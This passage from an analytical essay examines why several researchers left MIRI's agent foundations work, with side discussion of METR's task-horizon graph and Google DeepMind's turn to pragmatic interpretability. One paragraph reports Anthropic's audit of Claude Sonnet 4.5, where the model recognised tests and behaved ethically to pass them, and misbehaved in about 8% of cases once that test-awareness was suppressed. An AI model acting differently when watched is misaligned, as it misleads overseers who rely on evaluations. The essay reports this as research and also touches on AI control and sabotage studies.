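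The rate is less certain than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed a later version of the data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They accept that the horizons have grown exponentially, but equal steps on the graph don't always represent equal gains in ability.

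The technologist Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, saying that records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google show it completing much shorter tasks than the graph suggests. He adds that between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts based on the graph. Such records are better evidence about real work than a set of tests. But the OpenAI trend covers only a few months at one company, and the companies decide which records to publish.

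METR's own staff have also urged caution. Sydney Von Arx, one of Kwa's co-authors, said that people were reading too much into the graph, according to the journalist Derek Thompson.

The deeper problem is that the method depends on tasks a computer can mark. In a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and warned that AI abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the new tasks include some that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

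Wentworth could fairly say that the famous graph covers only problems that are easy to study. But METR found this out by testing and then moved towards harder ones. Wentworth's description of Bob leaves out that a person can start with an easy problem and use it to find out where the hard one begins.

### Interpretability's own doubts

Interpretability, one of the two fields that had excited Kwa in 2023, looks less encouraging. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network piece by piece. Within about two years, some researchers in that branch were making complaints much like those about agent foundations.

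Daniel Tan wrote in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024) that mechanistic interpretability seemed "conceptually bottlenecked". Its researchers describe a network in terms of "features", the concepts it uses internally, but couldn't agree on what a feature is or how to extract one. Tan thought that if the method worked well, researchers should already have mapped many interesting mechanisms in openly available models with about seven billion parameters. But he thought the most interesting one was still an early finding about grammar, the mechanism that lets a small model continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

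He looked for the mechanism by which a small Google model refuses harmful requests, and found little of interest. After six months he had made less progress than he hoped, partly, he said, because he lacked good mentors and collaborators. He thought the biggest cause was a lack of motivation, because he didn't enjoy improving the field's basic methods. He wanted to know what a model believes and is trying to do. He went to work under Owain Evans, whose research he admired, on experiments that studied models' behaviour.

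Kwa had made similar complaints about agent foundations a year earlier, including about mentors and not enjoying the work, so such complaints can't all be due to something specific to MIRI or pure theory. Tan's case also shows that researchers don't always follow success. He felt torn about leaving mechanistic interpretability because outsiders were becoming more optimistic about it just as he lost faith in it.

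Late in 2025 a whole team changed direction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces that the company's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team's main example of what had gone wrong is its work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite the activity of the first as a combination of a few patterns, in the hope that each pattern stands for one concept. In the simplest version, training minimises

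|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

Here x is the original activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, and fᵢ is the strength of pattern i. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using too many patterns at once. λ sets the balance between them.

The team spent much of 2024 improving this trade-off, and their measurements gave them some feedback. But nobody could say how small the error had to be before the patterns became useful, or what a slightly smaller error meant. Nanda said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't think he had learned that much in the first half of the year. Agent theorists had the same trouble with their proofs.

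The team learned more when it began to use proxy tasks. A proxy task is one that researchers can try on current models and score objectively, and success at it should make them more confident that they are approaching their real goal. For example, a detector built from the autoencoder's few readable patterns mostly handled unfamiliar data no better than an ordinary detector, though the team had expected it to. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it can recall facts about a particular person or place, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

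In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders also did no better than a much simpler method, despite years of effort by the field. The rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model worked, bad behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Researchers have to check that such a change removes the suspicion of being tested and doesn't cause the bad behaviour by itself.

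Turner's maze experiments led to tools called steering vectors. A few years later, the same sort of tool helped a company find a fault in its own safety tests. That is a much more direct use than anyone has found for the theorems on power-seeking, but it is still modest, because it repaired a test and did not explain the model's goals.

Google DeepMind's team treats complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and judges it by what it lets people do. It doesn't claim that the goal is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. Critics of agent foundations had asked for the same standard, but interpretability researchers could apply it much more easily because they could test promising ideas on real models and see whether they failed. Within about a year, the team found that it was putting too much into sparse autoencoders.

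In 2023 Kwa suspected that conceptual confusion might hold back interpretability more than it held back agent foundations. He thought alignment probably didn't need a theory of agents far ahead of what people knew about machine learning. The dispute over features supports his suspicion about interpretability. It also means that researchers who left agent foundations to escape vague concepts could encounter them again in their new field, although they would have much more data there.

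The pragmatic approach has a drawback for problems like MIRI's. The team allows curiosity-driven work, but aims to stop after two weeks and look for an objective task to test whether it has found anything. Few of the definitions in agent foundations would have met that standard. When the best available proxy tasks are very poor, the team usually recommends waiting until models are capable enough to study. Researchers asking how to trust a successor smarter than oneself could have to wait until that successor exists.

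## Do the stated reasons explain who left and who stayed?

Kwa and his five teammates at MIRI had the same mentor, worked on the same subject and saw the same disappointing results. If those facts were enough to make people leave agent foundations, all six should have reached similar conclusions.

### Kwa's teammates

Three of the five gave their views in the dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues published. Jeremy Gillen shared Kwa's disappointment with the results, but he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life and wanted to continue. He planned to practise on smaller, similar problems, such as simple kinds of self-reference, partly to find out whether he was good enough to continue. Gillen later became an independent researcher on ontology identification, the problem of finding the things people care about inside an AI system's model of the world. He was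 still publishing on how agents pursue flawed goals in January 2025.

Vivek Hebbar looked just as likely to stay. The team had formed around him, he was still excited about a direction he had started in June 2023, and his problem felt concrete enough to work on, although he was far from defining it formally. Yet he went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. The MATS website profiles *Vivek Hebbar* and *James Lucassen* list him and Lucassen, a former teammate, as technical staff there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, is presumably the "Buck" whose criticisms would have made Kwa leave sooner. Both Hebbar and Lucassen later went to work for him, which suggests that his arguments, or knowing him, affected other careers besides Kwa's.

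By April 2025 Hebbar was writing about how to stop AI systems from sabotaging research. But in March 2026 he returned to one of the oldest topics in agent foundations with *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on functional decision theory. One of its examples is a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver can predict perfectly whether the traveller will pay for a lift after reaching town, and rescues only people who will. Rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller, and paying costs 1. Someone who has already reached town gains nothing by paying, so causal reasoning recommends keeping the money, and the driver, who foresees this, drives on. Functional decision theory tells the traveller to choose as if setting the output of their own decision algorithm, on which the driver's prediction also depends. Paying then yields

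1,000 − 1 = 999

and refusing yields 0. Hebbar was trying to define what "setting" the output means, a problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda, so his interest in the subject outlasted his job at the institute.

Lucassen, who joined the team in early 2023, does not see his new field as a replacement for the old one either. In a LessWrong comment, he calls AI control "a stopgap measure" that will work only up to some unknown level of ability, after which people will need another source of safety, such as alignment.

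Peter Barnett was more torn than the others. He felt that nearly everyone else in alignment was working with confused concepts and could not see the important parts of the problem. He thought his team's type of research might be the only technical work that helped if MIRI's view of alignment was right, but that it was worth far less if MIRI was wrong. He also wondered whether the technical side might be too hard even if MIRI was right, in which case he should turn to communications and politics. MIRI's staff page *Peter Barnett* now lists him as a founding researcher of its Technical Governance Team, and MATS's page *Peter Barnett* describes his work there as strategy and plans for preventing catastrophe.

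Barnett's new work follows from the doubt he expressed in 2023, but MIRI was also moving towards policy, so he could change fields without changing jobs. Outsiders cannot tell whether he would have gone into governance if MIRI had kept hiring theorists.

Thomas Larsen had published his case for buying time about two months before he joined the team. He may still have wanted to find out whether he could become one of the best researchers, which he and his co-authors thought some months of research would often show. He then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen* describes him as "a former AI safety researcher". MATS's *Thomas Larsen* says he then moved to the AI Futures Project, where he co-wrote *AI 2027*. The faults of Kwa's project may have hurried him out of technical work, but they can't have given him the idea of buying time,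 which he had already argued for in print.

Kwa has moved again, from METR to OpenAI. Of the six, only Gillen appears to have kept agent foundations as his main work.

What the researchers said in 2023 about concrete problems and results would have been a poor guide to who left and who stayed. Hebbar rejected Kwa's complaint about a lack of concrete problems, but both ended up doing empirical work. Gillen accepted that the project had failed but carried on. Funding also favored leaving. As far as Kwa knew in September 2023, MIRI was not hiring for the theory his team had been doing, so a teammate who wanted to continue would probably have needed a grant, while other parts of AI safety offered salaries.

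### Why others stayed

Alex Altair, who has never worked on Kwa's team, has stayed in agent foundations although he agrees with much of the case for leaving. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), he says that an extra person would typically do more good by slowing AI down than by joining the field. He stays because he thinks he is much better at theory than at the alternatives.

An invented example shows how both beliefs can be true. Suppose an hour of policy work to slow AI down is worth three times as much as an hour of theory when the same average person does both. If Altair is average at policy but five times as good as average at theory, his hour is worth 3 in policy and 5 in theory, so he should do theory even if most people should work on policy. He also thinks that nobody has any part of AI safety under control, so whichever of the two he chose, he would have to hope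 that other people dealt with the other.

Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave, and he wants his theory to help someone examine a trained network and tell whether it contains an agent. He does not expect to build a provably safe AGI. His aims are more modest than what MIRI's most ambitious supporters promised, so the arrival of deep learning undermined them less.

Vanessa Kosoy, the theorist behind infra-Bayesianism and a former MIRI beneficiary, blamed the institute for its failure. Someone who blames the institute can continue the research elsewhere, as she did with her own mathematical programme. Kwa blamed inexperience and management too, but he also came to believe that the subject was unusually hard for a beginner.

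Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, defends theory but also sees value in other approaches. After John Wentworth argued that most of the field studies whatever is easy, Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he found sparse autoencoders exciting and that alarming demonstrations probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays do. He considers mathematical research programmes neglected and possibly crucial, but grants that theory may come too late or fail to produce results. If it succeeds, he expects it to do so by engaging with ordinary machine learning.

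Gietelink Oldenziel quoted with approval a colleague's advice that people who disagree with the mainstream should show that they are right, ideally by doing the thing better. He treated this as a standard for theorists to meet. Andrew Critch had given Turner nearly the same advice, and Turner responded by taking up experiments.

Demski still planned to continue in 2025, despite his short timelines. He had been advised against retraining, for a reason that resembles Altair's. That reason is strongest for people who have already spent years learning the subject. Kwa had spent one year on it, much of it part-time, so he gave up far less by leaving.

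### Where their beliefs differed

Gillen and Soares both think alignment is very hard, but Gillen kept working on theory and Soares stopped supporting it. Kwa put less than 80% probability on Soares's account of the sharp left turn being basically true, and thought he could be persuaded of perhaps a third of the views they disagreed on. But he did not think alignment was easy. When Soares compared its difficulty to that of scientific problems people have already solved, Kwa answered that problem difficulty roughly follows a power law, with a few problems enormously harder than the rest, so past successes offer limited reassurance.

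A researcher's view of how hard alignment is therefore doesn't directly determine what they work on. Agent foundations is most attractive to people who think the difficulty is somewhere between easy and extreme. If alignment is easy, engineers will manage it without a theory of agents, and if it is extremely hard, nobody now alive will find the theory in time. Turner and Soares both moved away from this mathematics, Turner because he came to think that much of the case for danger was wrong, and Soares because he thought the problem was beyond present researchers.

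A mathematician who works on a different part of AI safety expects alignment problems of varying difficulty to arrive in waves, with people having to survive each wave to face the next. Experiments on present models may be enough for the early waves. Later systems could be closer to ideal agents and further from human intuition, as small particles are in physics, and people would then need abstract theory. On this view, the field should keep some theorists even if most of the immediate work is empirical, though it is less clear who those theorists should be.

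People also disagree about whether research with a small chance of success is worth supporting, though their careers don't always reflect their views. Larsen left theory but still funds it. Of the $100,000 he gave away through the funding site Manifund from 2025 onwards, $80,000 went to two theoretical projects. One grant supported a researcher whose agenda he considered "very hard and unlikely to pan out", though "big if true", cheap and neglected. The other supported a team studying how agents can coordinate without contact by reasoning about each other. Larsen thought the team was fairly likely to make no progress, and he was not certain that progress would be good. He also argues, in The Intelligence Horizon's podcast episode *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027)*, that superintelligence could plausibly arrive within a few years, and he is pessimistic that people will deal with the risks in time.

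A donor can spread long shots in a way that a researcher can't. If ten independent projects each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

but a person who works on one of them still has a 2% chance. Someone who cared only about the average benefit to the world would ignore this difference. Most people also want some prospect that their own years of work will come to something. Kwa had joined MIRI on a long shot himself, so he was evidently willing to take one. He left after he had learned more about the odds.

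Kwa differs from Gillen and Hebbar more clearly in tolerance for vague problems than in any belief about AI. In the comments on Bird Concept and colleagues, even the reader who argued most strongly for deconfusion accepted that someone who hasn't found it useful could reasonably work on concrete problems. In the comments on Altair's agenda, another reader asked how anybody would know whether the field was making real progress. Someone replied that Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a publishable idea, and that pressure for quick results could destroy such work. The reader who had asked the question agreed about the danger but thought people had to at least try to get feedback faster. Discomfort with vague problems may be enough to make someone leave agent foundations, but Hebbar's career suggests that people who are comfortable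 with them can leave too.

The last difference concerns how much help to expect from AI. In the comments on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a reader argued that automated researchers could soon produce so much ordinary safety research that nobody would need AI better than a human researcher. The reader cited a forecast that by 2030 a company could run enough copies of its model to do 1.8 million years of human work. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would need a fifth of a year:

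1,800,000 × 5 × 0.2 = 1,800,000

A person who believes this has good reason to spend the next few years on AI control, which aims to make AI assistants safe to use, and to leave the theory to those assistants.

Gillen saw two possibilities. If the copies were real agents with goals of their own, people would have to persuade a small civilisation to work on somebody else's problem, and give it the freedom to gain tens of thousands of lifetimes of experience. If the copies could complete well-defined tasks but not direct research, progress would depend on the few people able to tell them what to do, who would presumably be doing agent foundations, and the speed-up would be moderate. The reader was less sure about agent foundations than about other safety research, because automated researchers get weaker feedback in it, but thought that automatic reviews and some human judgment would help a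 lot.

So far the evidence fits Gillen's second possibility better. In September 2026 Kwa shared OpenAI's *Research acceleration* on LessWrong. OpenAI claims to have a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Such a system greatly helps someone who already knows which experiment to run, but is much less help to a theorist looking for the right definition. The systems are improving quickly, though, and a few more years could change this.

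### How far to trust the reasons

Public explanations come from people who were willing to give them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of the field, sought a range of opinions and backgrounds but has no participants from MIRI, the institute where most of this story took place. The interviewer approached several MIRI staff, but none was available.

Those who do speak may hold back. Kosoy hesitated to criticise MIRI while it was paying her. In the dialogue, Kwa said he was leaving things out because he did not know how much Soares would want him to share, and he had been afraid to raise many of his disagreements while they worked together. Time also changes what people remember. Turner explained his move almost two years after he made it. Kwa described the shortage of concrete problems in September 2023, only about six months after he noticed it, but by then he had already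 chosen his next field.

Kwa also gave half a dozen reasons, and no single case can show which mattered most. The comparison with Gillen helps a little. Gillen was also inexperienced and worked under the same secrecy rules, which he considered basically reasonable, so neither inexperience nor secrecy was enough by itself to make a person leave.

However, Kwa and Gillen worked on the project mostly at different stages. Barnett remembers it improving markedly around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted and began learning specific methods. Kwa spent most of his hours on the project before then, working full-time from September to March and then about a quarter of his time. Gillen arrived in May, so he was there for nearly all of the better period, and he especially valued the mentoring of the last few months. This difference in timing could explain much of their disagreement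 even if they held the same views about AI.

Personal relations matter too. Gillen says he seems unusually compatible with Soares emotionally, and that he found him about as respectful as Kwa. But in *Related discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI research*, someone who had worked on MIRI's operations team described bad experiences with Soares. Soares replied that the descriptions seemed accurate but lacked some context, and that he would have preferred the experience not to be bad. MIRI said that Soares was not directly managing anyone at that point and that new research staff would have another manager by default.

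None of this makes Kwa's complaints false, but it narrows their scope. He did not think the team would have done better without Soares, because he saw the entire point of the project as understanding Soares's way of thinking and betting on it. Without that, he thought, nothing would have set the team apart from other junior researchers. The year is therefore fairly good evidence about that bet, but weaker evidence about Altair's or Kosoy's research, which doesn't depend on learning to think like Soares.

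### What they could have checked

Researchers could check some of these reasons from the start. Kwa's team could have asked outsiders in its first month whether its ideas were new. It studied older AI systems that reason with explicit symbols and wrote from scratch a standard program for solving logic puzzles, but it read only a few papers and did not look closely at neighbouring fields such as mathematical logic. Kwa had the impression that most attempts at symbolic AI had failed, but he never found a good explanation of why, which a specialist might have given him in an afternoon. He checked his complaint about concrete problems as he went along by counting how many the team had found, and he cut his hours when the number was too low.

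Anyone could judge the published theorems, and Turner could test some of his ideas about goals on a small network within weeks of leaving theory. But nobody could test a nine-year forecast in 2023. Even people who watch the trends closely still rely on models of the future. Kwa, for example, used one in February 2026 to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Claims about how hard it will be to align a superintelligence are even harder to test.

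Researchers can say in advance what would count against their own choice. Gillen came close to this when he planned to find out whether he was good at a particular class of problems. Altair, who began at the start of 2022, disliked giving time estimates, but he compared himself to a doctoral student and gave some anyway. After three years he expected to have something he could write up as a paper, even if nobody noticed it. After six, at the end of 2027, he hoped to have a substantial body of results, including negative ones.
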